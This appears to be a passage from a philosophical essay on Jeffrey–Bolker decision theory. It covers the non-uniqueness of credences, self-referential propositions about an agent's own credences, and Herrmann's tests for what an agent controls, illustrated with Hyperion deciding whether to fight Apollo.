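Her preference makes sense if we think of the two propositions as news. If she learns there will be either war or fine weather, she can be almost sure of fine weather, because the probability of war is only about 0.2%. If she learns there will be either war or a windfall, the probability of war is about 99.9%.

In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, the agent ranks gambles with stated probabilities, and an axiom called **independence** rules out a reversal like this. If she prefers one prize to another, she must also prefer a gamble on the better prize to a gamble on the worse one, as long as the probabilities and the other outcome are the same. With a fair coin, for example, war on heads and fine weather on tails scores −499.5, while war on heads and a windfall on tails scores −450. A similar result follows from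 the axioms of Savage's theory.

Those theories can hold the probabilities fixed because the gamble determines them, whatever the prizes are. In Jeffrey's theory, each proposition already has its own probability. To make a windfall as likely as fine weather, the agent would have to imagine a mechanism like the one that connected the coin to the missiles. Because Jeffrey's theory is austere, she doesn't need to imagine one.

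So the agent is consistent, and she still ranks propositions by their expected desirability. Independence fails here only because fine weather and the windfall aren't equally probable. If they were, her preference between them would carry over when we added "or war" to each.

### What preference leaves open

Savage's theorem gives exactly one probability function. Bolker's usually gives many, along with a different set of desirabilities for each. His uniqueness theorem specifies which other pairs represent the same preferences. Let T be the necessary proposition. A pair P′ and v′ represents the same ranking as P and v exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

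v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP,

and three conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking the right way up.
- c · v(T) + d = 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- c · v(A) + d · P(A) > 0 for every possible proposition A, which keeps the new probabilities positive.

Since v(A) = P(A)U(A), we can also write the change as

P′(A) = P(A) · (cU(A) + d) and U′(A) = (aU(A) + b) / (cU(A) + d).

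When c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability change, as they might in Savage's theory. Otherwise, the new probability of a proposition depends partly on how desirable the agent finds it.

Suppose, for example, that an agent cares only about whether X is true. Let Y be "not X", with P(X) = P(Y) = 1/2, U(X) = 1 and U(Y) = −1, so that every desirability lies between −1 and 1. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1, all three conditions hold. In particular, U(T) = 0, so the new probabilities add up to 1, and cU(A) + d is always at least 1/2.

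| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Y | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| X or Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In one description she thinks X and Y equally likely, and likes X as much as she dislikes Y. In the other she thinks X three times as likely as Y, but dislikes Y much more than she likes X. Both descriptions give her the same preferences, because a utility of U in the first becomes U/(U/2 + 1) in the second, which increases as U increases.

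Now let X be "I go to the gym" and Y "I don't". Her preferences don't determine whether her credence that she will go is 1/2 or 3/4. With a, b and d as before, any c strictly between −1 and 1 satisfies the conditions and gives P′(X) = (1 + c)/2, so her preferences are compatible with her having any credence in X strictly between 0 and 1.

Her preferences do fix the ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions, because the transformation multiplies both probabilities by the same amount. The impartiality test compares propositions of this kind. If she doesn't care how a coin lands, and how it lands gives her no evidence about anything she does care about, her credence in heads is the same in every description. But an agent who is deciding what to do usually finds some options more desirable than others, and her preferences don't fix the relative probabilities of those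 options.

In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences determine her credences, but she can't have credences about her own acts. Jeffrey's theory allows credences about acts, but her preferences don't determine a unique set of credences, perhaps because the theory assumes less. Savage can compare the probabilities of heads and rain by asking whether the agent would rather win a prize on heads or the same prize on rain. Jeffrey has to compare propositions that already have their own desirabilities, so a preference for one over another can reflect belief, desire or both.

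This doesn't affect the rule "take the option with the highest desirability", since every description ranks the options in the same way. The agent can also still have a definite credence that she will go to the gym. We could assume, rather than derive, that she has credences and desirabilities that obey the averaging formula. But if her credences only summarise her preferences, there will often be no fact about how likely she thinks she is to do something. Herrmann assumes a unique probability in the rest of his work and leaves open how far his account needs one.

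### Fixing the probabilities

Bolker's own remedy is to require desirability to be unbounded above and below, so that U takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. The new probabilities must be positive, so cU(A) + d must be positive for every A. With U unbounded in both directions, this is possible only when c = 0, and P′ is then the same as P.

Unbounded desirability doesn't require an infinitely good outcome, because the propositions with extreme desirabilities can be extremely improbable. But requiring it excludes an agent who cares only about going to the gym, and she doesn't seem irrational. Mongin and Baccelli find the condition artificial. They also object that it constrains the numbers that represent an agent's preferences, when it should constrain the preferences themselves.

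Another remedy is to let the agent have beliefs that we don't derive from her preferences. Joyce (1999) generalises Bolker's theorem in this way. His agent ranks propositions by likelihood as well as by preference, and a coherence condition links the two rankings. When the likelihood ranking meets certain conditions, there is a unique probability function, and desirability is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Herrmann reports a similar result by Arif Ahmed, which starts from judgements of equal confidence.

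In the gym example, a single judgement of equal confidence is enough to fix c. If she is as confident that she will go as that she won't, then (1 + c)/2 = (1 − c)/2, so c = 0. The judgement doesn't have to be about her own acts. In a richer example, suppose she is equally confident of sun and rain tomorrow, and prefers sun. Only one of the probability functions that fit her preferences can give sun and rain the same probability, and that function also fixes her credence in each of her acts. So someone who doubts that we should ask an agent how likely she is to do something could instead infer the answer from her preferences and her judgement about the weather.

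Mongin and Baccelli object that these remedies depart from the main tradition in decision theory, which derives both beliefs and desires from preferences alone. Joyce accepts the departure, because he denies that the laws of rational belief rest on the laws of rational desire. Subjective naturalism gives us little reason to side with the tradition, because it requires a model to include the agent's beliefs but doesn't require them to be derivable from her preferences.

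One remedy that stays within the tradition is to give the agent more things to rank. Bradley (2007), in *A unified Bayesian decision theory*, adds conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match is off". An earlier paper, *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, also adds conditionals to Jeffrey's theory, and treats preferring one sentence to another as preferring to receive the news the first conveys. Its theorem gives a unique probability function, and a desirability function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The probability of a conditional is the probability of its second part given its first.

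Bradley uses conjunctions of conditionals to reconstruct Savage's acts, which seems to bring back the gambles that Jeffrey wanted to avoid. But an agent who thinks that a coin toss has no bearing on whether there will be a war can rank "if the coin lands heads, there is war" without imagining a mechanism that connects the two. Her credence in the conditional equals her credence in war, so she is ranking news that she considers very unlikely, as she does elsewhere in the theory. Austerity would be at risk only if the enlarged algebra included conditionals that she was certain were false and the theory required her to rank them.

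### What Mongin and Baccelli object to

Mongin and Baccelli were responding to the published version of Bradley's book, which uses an enriched form of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to reorganise decision theory and to recover Savage's theory as a special case. They doubt that the theory can do all this. Bradley (2022) replies in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* and concedes a good deal.

They complain that Jeffrey blurs the distinctions between acts, states and consequences instead of formalising them better. Bolker had himself admitted to blurring an often useful distinction, and they think the blurring is a major reason mathematical decision theorists have not taken to the theory. The complaint is reasonable if the theory is a tool for analysing decisions. It is weaker if the theory is a model of an agent who regards her own acts as events in the world, because such an agent needs acts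 and events to be the same kind of thing. But she also needs to know which propositions she can make true, and Herrmann agrees that the theory doesn't represent how she works this out.

Mongin and Baccelli also argue that Bolker's theorem has few applications because it requires a complete, atomless algebra. Savage's theory has a similar problem because it needs infinitely many states, but economists who want finitely many can use other theorems that lead to the same rule. Bolker's theorem has fewer substitutes. Mongin and Baccelli cite two versions for finite algebras, which show that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist but not how far they are unique. A theorem by David Ahn comes closer to Bolker's conclusions, but its agent ranks sets of lotteries.

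Mongin and Baccelli have a more specific objection to Bradley's recovery of Savage's theory. Bradley's formula for the expected utility of an act multiplies the probabilities (P) of states by the desirabilities (U) of what happens in them. Replacing P and U with another pair that fits the same preferences may change the result. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows such replacements, so it can't support the formula. Bradley replies that his book relies mainly on Joyce's theorem, which rules them out, and that he could equally have used his own 2007 theorem, which also rules them out but doesn't treat comparative belief as basic. This seems to answer the objection about uniqueness, but his reply doesn't address Mongin and Baccelli's request for a check that the algebra stays complete and atomless when conditionals are added.

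He does agree with them about the size of the algebra. His book aims to describe agents with limited time and attention, and he accepts that an atomless algebra seems to be in tension with that aim, especially if the agent must have a preference between every two propositions in it. This is partly why he develops a theory of incomplete preferences later in the book, in which an agent can consider two propositions without yet having a view about which she would prefer to be true.

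## Can the agent's picture of the world include her own beliefs without contradiction?

The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms place no restriction on what propositions are about, so some propositions can be about the agent's own credences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives "I will have credence x in Y at time t" as an example of a proposition the algebra can contain. Such propositions cause problems only when they are about the agent's credence in themselves, and how serious the problems are depends on how well she knows her own credences.

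### How a credence becomes a proposition

On Friday, a woman wonders whether it will rain on Sunday. A forecast will come out on Saturday, and she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it will predict rain. Her credence in rain will be 0.8 if she reads a forecast of rain and 0.2 if she reads a forecast of no rain. There is also a 1 in 4 chance, unrelated to the weather, that she will forget to look.

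| What happens on Saturday | Her credence on Friday that it will | Her credence in rain on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| She reads a forecast of rain | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| She reads a forecast of dry weather | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| She forgets to look | 0.25 | 0.44 |

On Friday, her credence in "Tomorrow my credence in rain will be above 0.7" is 0.3, because it is true only in the first row. Her credence that the forecast will predict rain is higher, at 0.4, because she might not read a forecast that predicts rain.

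Herrmann represents this difference with a device from Hild (1998), in *Auto-Epistemology and Updating*. An **evidence function** takes a time and a possible world, and returns the total evidence that the agent receives at that time in that world. If E is the proposition that the forecast predicts rain, L(E) is the proposition that she learns E. Herrmann assumes that she learns only truths, so L(E) implies E, but E doesn't imply L(E). He also requires the worlds in which she learns E to form a proposition in her own algebra, which keeps her possible evidence within what she can think about. (He later uses L(E) to test what she takes to be under her control.)

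Propositions about future credences also appear in the principle of **reflection**, which tells an agent to defer to her future opinions. Herrmann quotes a formulation by the philosopher Simon Huttegger. If P_f(A) is her future credence in A, then

P(A | P_f(A) = r) = r,

whenever the proposition P_f(A) = r has positive probability. The woman satisfies this condition. Given that her credence in rain on Saturday will be 0.8, her credence in rain on Friday is also 0.8. It follows that her credence on Friday equals the average of her possible credences on Saturday, weighted by their probabilities: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.44.

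An agent shouldn't always defer to her future self, as the reflection principle requires. If she expects a salesman to leave her 90% confident that a car is good whatever its condition, she has no reason to be 90% confident now. Huttegger therefore treats reflection as a diagnostic. An agent who violates it can't also think that she will form her future beliefs rationally. Satisfying it doesn't show that she does think so, because she might satisfy it by accident.

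### A proposition about its own credence

Hild starts with a base algebra and adds propositions about the agent's epistemic state. Spohn (2023) also starts with a fixed algebra of "worldly" propositions, about external matters. He identifies the proposition that your prior credence in A is x with the set of possible probability functions that give A the value x. Your actual credences then cover worldly propositions, propositions about your credences in them, and combinations of the two.

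Richness may require more, since the woman might also wonder how sure she will be on Saturday about her credence on Sunday. We could add such propositions in layers, each about her credences in propositions from the layers below. No proposition in these layers would be about her credence in that same proposition.

Suppose we add a self-referential proposition anyway. Let S be the proposition "my credence in S is below 1/2", and suppose the agent is always certain, and right, about her own credences.

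- If her credence in S is below 1/2, then S is true. She knows that her credence is below 1/2, so she is certain of S, and her credence in it is 1.
- If her credence in S is 1/2 or more, then S is false. She knows this too, so her credence in S is 0.

Each case contradicts itself, so she has no coherent credence in S.

However, this doesn't show that her credences are incoherent, because S may not be in her algebra. A proposition is a set of worlds, and writing down a sentence doesn't guarantee that a corresponding set exists. S would have to contain exactly the worlds in which she gives S a credence below 1/2. The two cases show that no set meets this description if she knows her credences in every world.

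If she doesn't know her own credences perfectly, S can exist. Suppose there are two worlds, and her credences depend on which one she is in.

| World she is in | Her credence that it is world 1 | Her credence that it is world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| World 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Let S be the proposition that the agent is in world 1. Her credence in S is 0.4 in world 1 and 0.6 in world 2, so S is true exactly when her credence in it is below 1/2. Her credences obey the laws of probability in both worlds. In world 1 she gives a credence of only 0.4 to the true proposition that her credence in S is 0.4, but she can be wrong about herself in this way without being incoherent.

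An agent who is uncertain about her present credences still faces a problem with a similar proposition about tomorrow. Let F be "tomorrow my credence in F will be below 1/2". If she conditions on that credence being below 1/2, F is certain to be true, but reflection requires her conditional credence in F to be below 1/2. If she conditions on it being 1/2 or more, F is certain to be false, but reflection requires a conditional credence of at least 1/2. So if she satisfies reflection for every proposition in her algebra, the algebra can't contain F.

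### Coherence without self-knowledge

The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms don't require the agent's probability function P to match her beliefs about P. If Bolker's theorem gives the woman a credence of 0.44 in rain, she can still have a credence of 0.9 in "my credence in rain is above 0.7". She would be wrong about her own credence, but her preferences could still satisfy averaging, impartiality and continuity. The contradiction about S therefore depends on an assumption that Jeffrey and Bolker don't make.

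We might also reject this assumption for independent reasons. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, argue that we are imperfectly reliable at identifying our own credences, utilities and available acts. Levinstein also co-wrote *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, and the two positions fit together well, because an agent who regards herself as part of the world should presumably expect to make mistakes about herself, as she does about everything else.

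In a Jeffrey–Bolker algebra, perfect self-knowledge also makes every proposition about the agent's present credences either necessary or impossible. Suppose the woman is certain that her present credence in rain is 0.44. Then "my present credence in rain is 0.5" has probability zero, and because her probability function is strictly positive, it must be the impossible proposition. For the same reason, "my present credence in rain is 0.44" must be the necessary proposition. She can still be unsure what she will think tomorrow. The result follows from the definitions, and it suggests that an austere model is informative about an agent's present beliefs only if she is unsure of them.

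A further complication is that her preferences usually leave her credences partly undetermined. In the gym example, "my credence that I will go is above 0.6" is true on one description that fits her preferences and false on another. The algebra can include this proposition only if something else fixes her credences, such as Joyce's ranking of propositions by likelihood.

### When credences apply to sentences

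Saying that S isn't in the algebra may seem too easy, since the agent seems to understand the sentence and richness requires the model to include whatever she reasons about. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* even says that richness covers "self-referential" propositions, although its examples are about the agent's acts and credences, and none refers to itself. One way to take S seriously is to assign probabilities to sentences, because a language that can describe its own sentences can construct one like S.

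*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024) gives axioms for an agent who assigns probabilities to claims about her own probabilities. The basic system adapts the ordinary laws of probability and adds a rule, **necessitation**, which gives probability 1 to anything provable in the system. The system is consistent, but it allows very little self-knowledge. It becomes inconsistent if we add either the axiom that an agent who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it, or the axiom that an agent who is less than certain of something is certain that she is less than certain of it. We can consistently add the converse of the first axiom, that an agent who is certain that she is certain of something is certain of it.

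The proofs apply necessitation to the new axiom, so they assume that the agent is certain of the axiom as well. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the first inconsistency doesn't rule out a model in which an agent happens to be certain of all her certainties. The contradiction comes from making this a law that she must accept about herself.

A further result that matters for austerity concerns **regularity**, the principle that only necessary truths have probability 1. Strict positivity is a version of regularity, because if only the impossible proposition has probability 0, only the necessary one has probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues note that regularity and necessitation together lead to a contradiction. Consider the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1". If the agent's credence in it is 1, then by regularity the sentence is true, so her credence is below 1, which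 is a contradiction. Her credence must therefore be below 1. But this proves the sentence, so by necessitation her credence in it is 1.

They avoid the contradiction by rejecting regularity, as most philosophers do. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can't reject regularity, but she can avoid the contradiction because her credences apply to propositions, and her algebra need not contain a proposition that matches this sentence. In fact, it can't contain one if in every world she gives that world positive probability. Suppose the proposition were false in some world. Her credence in it there would have to be 1, which would leave no probability for the world she was in. So it would have to be true in every world. But then her credence in it would always be 1, which would make it false. The two-world example shows that S is consistent with the same condition.

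### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved that if a consistent language of the usual kind can describe its own sentences, it can't define "true" for all of them, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that probability doesn't face quite the same limit. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

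The reflection principle proposed by Christiano and his co-authors concerns present probabilities, unlike Huttegger's. If a sentence's probability lies strictly between a and b, then the statement that it does has probability 1. They proved that for any consistent starting theory, some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies this principle, even for self-referential sentences. The proof gives no method of computing that assignment.

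On this approach, the agent's credence in S must be exactly 1/2. If it were lower, she would be certain that it was below 1/2, and so certain of S. If it were higher, she would be certain that S was false. At exactly 1/2, the principle makes her certain that her credence is between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it never makes her certain whether it is below 1/2. She knows her credence to any number of decimal places without knowing it exactly, which avoids the contradiction.

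We can't simply give these credences to a Jeffrey–Bolker agent, though. She has a credence of 1/2 that her credence in S is below 1/2, and she is certain that it is within 0.1 of 1/2, within 0.01, and so on. So each of these propositions has probability 1/2:

- My credence in S is below 1/2 by less than 0.1.
- My credence in S is below 1/2 by less than 0.01.
- My credence in S is below 1/2 by less than 0.001, and so on.

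No real number is below 1/2 by less than every positive amount, so the whole list can't be true together. But Bolker's algebra is complete, and his probability function is countably additive, which means that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive propositions is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The algebra must therefore contain a proposition that implies everything on the list and has probability 1/2. She would have to give a credence of 1/2 to something impossible, or believe in credences that aren't real numbers. This conflict is an inference from the two sets of definitions, and it suggests that the loophole depends on giving up countable additivity, which is part of Bolker's theorem.

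*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's work on truth. This approach can leave a sentence without a precise probability, so that we know only that it is between 0 and 1 inclusive. S could then stay in the agent's picture of the world, but the Jeffrey–Bolker framework would have to change, because it gives every proposition a single probability.

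### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Game theorists faced a similar problem when they modelled players who have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Their standard solution, which goes back to John Harsanyi in 1967, is to give each player a **type** that specifies her credences about the game and about the other players' types. Those types include the other players' credences about her, so a short description can generate beliefs about beliefs without end. Modern treatments often assume a "complete" type structure, one that contains all possible beliefs (Friedenberg and Keisler 2020).

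Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in the 1980s that, under suitable topological conditions, there is a universal type space containing every coherent hierarchy of such beliefs. Such models usually assume that each player is certain of her own type, and so has perfect self-knowledge. They avoid the contradiction about S because a type assigns credences only to events in the space, and no event in the space matches S. If we treat Friday's agent and Saturday's agent as two players, Friday's agent can have credences about Saturday's credences, and about what Saturday's agent thinks of hers. This reading is an extrapolation from the game theory, but it indicates that an agent can describe a great deal about herself without contradiction.

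The agent's picture can't include everything, however. In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, Brandenburger and Keisler distinguish believing something from **assuming** it. Bob believes a proposition if it is true in every state he considers possible. He assumes it if it is true in exactly those states, which makes it his strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Now suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

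This combination of beliefs is impossible, because Ann can neither believe nor fail to believe that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she believes it is wrong, then what Bob assumes about her is right according to her own beliefs, so she doesn't believe it is wrong. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then what he assumes about her is wrong according to her own beliefs, so she does believe it is wrong.

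Brandenburger and Keisler turn this into a theorem about models with two players. They call a model complete for a language if each player could assume any statement in that player's language that is true in some state. No model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "not", "and", "or", "all" and "some". In every model, one of six fairly simple statements, including "Bob rules out nothing", is true in some state but is not something the player could assume.

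The theorem has less bearing on a self-describing agent than its title might suggest. It concerns beliefs that are either held or not held, rather than credences, and it doesn't involve players' beliefs about themselves. Brandenburger and Keisler think the problem essentially involves more than one player, although they also mention a one-player impossibility result by other researchers. Their completeness condition is also stronger than richness, because a complete model must contain a state of mind for every statement a player could assume, whereas a rich model must contain only what a particular agent actually reasons about. If she reasons about someone who is reasoning about her, there will be some strongest beliefs that she can describe but nobody in her model could have.

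The theorem also depends on how expressive the language is. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed complete models for a language that has "and", "or", "all", "some", belief and assumption, but no negation. A Jeffrey–Bolker algebra must be closed under negation, but this needn't rule out the construction, because the model can contain the negation of a proposition without containing a player who assumes it.

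### A credence of exactly 0.37

Universal type spaces create a different problem for a strictly positive probability function. A model that allows every credence in rain from 0 to 1 contains uncountably many possible credences, and only countably many of them can have positive probability. (Fewer than ten can have a probability above 0.1, fewer than a hundred can have one above 0.01, and so on.)

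Suppose the woman thinks that her credence in rain on Saturday could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and spreads her probability evenly over that range. The probability that it will be between 0.36 and 0.38 is 1/30, and the probability that it will be between 0.369 and 0.371 is 1/300. The probability that it will be exactly 0.37 is zero, so strict positivity removes that proposition from her algebra and leaves only propositions about ranges.

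As with exact values of a physical constant, the model leaves out some propositions, but here they are about the agent herself. On Saturday she will have some exact credence, but on Friday she couldn't have considered the proposition that she would have it. If she does wonder whether her credence will be exactly 0.37, the model isn't rich enough to represent that. Austerity, as Herrmann states it, doesn't require us to remove the proposition, since the agent doesn't think it is impossible. The conflict arises because the model uses zero probability to represent what she regards as impossible.

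Huttegger's formulation of reflection is affected too, because it applies only when the proposition that her future credence is r has positive probability, and in this example no such proposition does. On Friday she could therefore have any credence in rain without violating it. We can repair the principle by using ranges, so that Friday's credence in rain, conditional on Saturday's credence being between 0.3 and 0.4, must also be between 0.3 and 0.4. We could also use the version that Herrmann gives later, in which her present credence equals her expected future credence. Here, that version requires a credence of 0.5 on Friday. Hild's evidence functions need a similar repair. If a thermometer could show any exact temperature, every proposition of the form "I learn that the temperature is exactly t" may have probability zero.

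There are several ways to bring exact credences back, and all of them have costs.

We could assume that the agent's credences come in steps of 0.01. There would then be 101 possible credences in rain, and each could have positive probability. The assumption is reasonable for an agent who can make only coarse distinctions, but less so for the ideal reasoner Herrmann has in mind. The agent would also have to regard having a credence of 0.375 as impossible.

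We could give positive probability only to the exact values she thinks about. This is sometimes right, as in the original forecast example, where she had good reason to give "exactly 0.44" a probability of 0.25 because that would be her credence if she forgot to look. But if nothing makes 0.37 special, merely thinking about it shouldn't make it more likely.

We could also give each exact value an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. But Bolker's theorem uses real numbers. Cieśliński and colleagues also warn that infinitesimal probability theories with regularity run into the contradiction described above when they assign probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities. So using infinitesimals to accommodate exact credences could make self-reference harder to deal with.

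### Does it help that no proposition settles everything?

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* suggests in a footnote that atomlessness has a "very naturalistic flavour". It credits part of the idea to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who recommended algebras of this kind to avoid problems with events of probability zero, and leaves a fuller discussion for later.

One reason to prefer an atomless algebra is that an atom would be as complete a description of the world as the agent could give. If the world included her, that description would have to settle all of her credences, including her credence in the description itself. In an atomless algebra she never has to consider such a proposition. She can always add more detail to her description of herself, which seems right for someone trying to understand a world that contains her.

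Atomlessness doesn't solve the problem of self-reference, though. In the two-world example, we could make the algebra atomless by adding an endless series of coin tosses to each world. The algebra would still contain S, and S would still be true exactly when her credence in it was below 1/2. If she had perfect self-knowledge, S would still be missing, since the argument against it doesn't involve atoms.

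Atomlessness also doesn't guarantee that only the impossible proposition has probability zero. Neither property implies the other, though a commenter on the post suggested that both might follow from the same axioms. The algebra for a single roll of a fair die has atoms, but only its impossible proposition has probability zero. Conversely, take the atomless algebra about which region of a line contains a certain point, and suppose the agent is certain that the point is in the left half. "It is in the right half" then has probability zero but is still distinct from the impossible proposition. To make the probability function strictly positive, we have to treat propositions as the same whenever the difference between them has probability zero, which is also what removes "exactly 0.37".

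*Our* description of her still includes the exact values, because Herrmann defines evidence functions on complete possible worlds. In each world she receives particular evidence on Saturday and ends up with an exact credence. If her possible credences are spread over a continuum, we can state facts about her that she can only approximate.

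## How can she tell, from inside that picture, what is under her control?

A Jeffrey–Bolker agent can have credences about the weather, her own credences and her own acts. But the theory treats all these propositions alike, so it doesn't distinguish the ones she can make true from the ones she can only learn about. Herrmann thinks Jeffrey's theory is still not rich enough in this respect. He proposes a set of tests for signs of control in the agent's credences and desirabilities.

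### Options supplied from outside

Herrmann takes his main example from John Keats's unfinished poem *Hyperion*. Hyperion, the old god of the sun, is deciding whether to fight his young rival Apollo. Apollo's sister Artemis may join Apollo's side. Hyperion can ask Phoebe, the goddess of prophecy, whether Artemis will join. Phoebe always tells the truth, but she may ignore the question.

We can add some illustrative numbers. Artemis joins with probability 0.5. Phoebe answers with probability 0.8 whether or not Artemis joins, and otherwise says nothing. Fighting Apollo alone is worth 100 to Hyperion, fighting both is worth −50, and fleeing is worth 0. If Phoebe says nothing, Hyperion can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25 from fighting, so he fights. He flees only if she tells him that Artemis will join.

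| Does Artemis join? | What Phoebe says | Probability | What Hyperion does | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "She will join" | 0.4 | Flees | 0 |
| Yes | Nothing | 0.1 | Fights | −50 |
| No | "She will stay away" | 0.4 | Fights | 100 |
| No | Nothing | 0.1 | Fights | 100 |

Before Phoebe speaks, Hyperion's credence that he will fight is 0.6, and his credence that Artemis will join is 0.5. No one could tell from these two numbers alone that he decides whether he fights but not whether Artemis joins.

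*From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* points out that the merit of a proposition depends partly on our control over how it comes true. If Hyperion had to fight whatever happened, "Artemis joins" would be worth −50 to him. If he could always flee in time, it would be worth 0. Its actual desirability is −10, because he expects to flee in 80% of the cases where she joins. Jeffrey's theory gets this value right by using Hyperion's credences about his own acts, but it doesn't represent the control that explains those credences.

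Jeffrey wrote that deliberation is a matter "not only of clarifying your preferences, but of identifying your options". But his theory, like Savage's, takes the options as given. Either the theorist lists them, or the agent does so by some process that the model leaves out. Herrmann considers both unsatisfactory, because a rich model should include the agent's reasoning about what she can do.

Herrmann sees his project as the next step in a sequence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's preferences, Savage added probabilities, and Jeffrey let the agent's own propositions determine what she ranks. Herrmann wants to derive her options as well.

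A recent extension of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory still takes the options as given. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model an agent who can refine her options before choosing. For example, an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange might first consider dividing it, then realise that the arborist could take the seeds and the baker the rind. London and Mohseni prove that, under certain conditions, an agent should expect to gain by splitting her best act into two more specific acts, because she can then choose the better one.

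But Hyperion could also split "I fight" into "I fight Apollo alone" and "I fight both of them", and he can't choose the better one. In London and Mohseni's model, the list of acts is separate from the agent's credences and utilities, and that list already sets the limits of her control. The model doesn't show how she could work out for herself which ways of splitting an act give her new options.

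### Control as a pattern of uncertainty

In any one possible world, Hyperion either fights or flees. Herrmann concludes that we won't find control by looking at worlds one at a time. What an agent takes herself to control depends on how her credences are spread over many worlds, and in particular on how her acts vary with what she learns.

He compares this to an account of chance that he attributes to the statistician Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose someone is about to watch a long series of coin tosses, and her credence in any sequence depends only on how many heads it contains, not on their order. De Finetti proved that if this would hold however long the series continued, her credences match those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed chance of landing heads and is unsure what that chance is. De Finetti didn't believe in objective chances, and he thought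 this symmetry in a person's uncertainty could explain our talk of chance without them.

The comparison with de Finetti helps explain what kind of account Herrmann is offering. But de Finetti had a theorem to support his view, and Herrmann doesn't prove that an agent who passes his tests must reason as if she believed in control.

Herrmann's argument about single worlds is also open to question. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, and Hyperion might think that a world in which he fights is also one in which he was able to flee. Herrmann allows that someone could develop such an account but thinks it would be hard to reconcile with austerity. However, austerity allows Hyperion's model to include unexercised abilities if he believes in them. Herrmann's tests are more useful for an agent who has no such beliefs, or who wants to know what those beliefs mean.

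### Complete control

If Hyperion controls whether he fights, then learning that fighting is a bad idea should make him less likely to fight. But learning how much harm Artemis could do him doesn't make her less likely to join. Herrmann calls the first pattern **desirability tracking**, which means that an option becomes more probable when the agent learns something that makes it the best one.

This requires Hyperion to be unsure what he will do. In Herrmann's account, Hyperion is unsure because he may still learn something that changes which option is best, such as an answer from Phoebe or the result of a calculation he hasn't finished. If he had to act immediately, or if nothing he could learn would change his mind, he would already be certain of his choice.

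Recall that L(E) is the proposition that the agent learns E, where E is everything she learns on that occasion. L(T), where T is the necessary proposition, therefore means that she learns nothing. We write U(A | E) for the desirability of A and E together. A set of mutually exclusive options that covers every case satisfies **strong desirability tracking** if, for each option A, there is a possible learning event L(E) such that

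1. U(A | E) > U(B | E) for every other option B, and
2. P(A | L(E)) = 1.

There must also be no possible learning event that satisfies the first clause for some option but not the second.

Under the first clause, E makes A the best option. Under the second, if the agent learns E, she is certain to take A, as we should expect if she is rational and has complete control. The final requirement excludes a set of options if she would respond well to some evidence but badly to other evidence.

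For fleeing, the relevant E is "Artemis joins". If she joins, fleeing is worth 0 and fighting −50. If Phoebe tells Hyperion that Artemis will join, he is certain to flee. But his credence that he will flee if Artemis joins is only 0.8, because Phoebe might not warn him. The test's second clause uses L(E) because a fact can guide his decision only if he learns it.

For fighting, Herrmann uses T rather than the seemingly obvious "Artemis stays away", because Hyperion never flees when Artemis stays away. "I flee and Artemis stays away" is therefore impossible in Hyperion's algebra and has no desirability, so there is nothing to compare fighting with. Before Phoebe speaks, fighting has a desirability of 75 and fleeing has a desirability of 0. Fighting is Hyperion's default, since he is certain to fight if he learns nothing.

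Fighting has a desirability of 75, even though Hyperion can expect only 25 from it if Phoebe is silent, because desirability measures the value of fighting as *news*. If he learned now that he was going to fight, he could infer that Phoebe wasn't going to warn him. His credence that Artemis will join would fall from 1/2 to 1/6, and fighting would therefore be worth 5/6 × 100 + 1/6 × (−50) = 75. Once Phoebe has ignored his question, he already knows that she hasn't warned him, so fighting is no further evidence about Artemis. His credence that Artemis will join stays at 1/2, and fighting is worth 25.

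The test also works for things Hyperion can't control. "Artemis stays away" has a desirability of 100 and "Artemis joins" −10. If he controlled which of them was true, then on learning nothing he would be certain that she would stay away, but his credence that she would is only 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the split that caused trouble earlier. "I fight Apollo alone" is the best of "I fight Apollo alone", "I fight both" and "I flee", but if Phoebe says nothing, his credence in it is also only 0.5. The test could therefore help to decide which refinements of an act give an agent new options.

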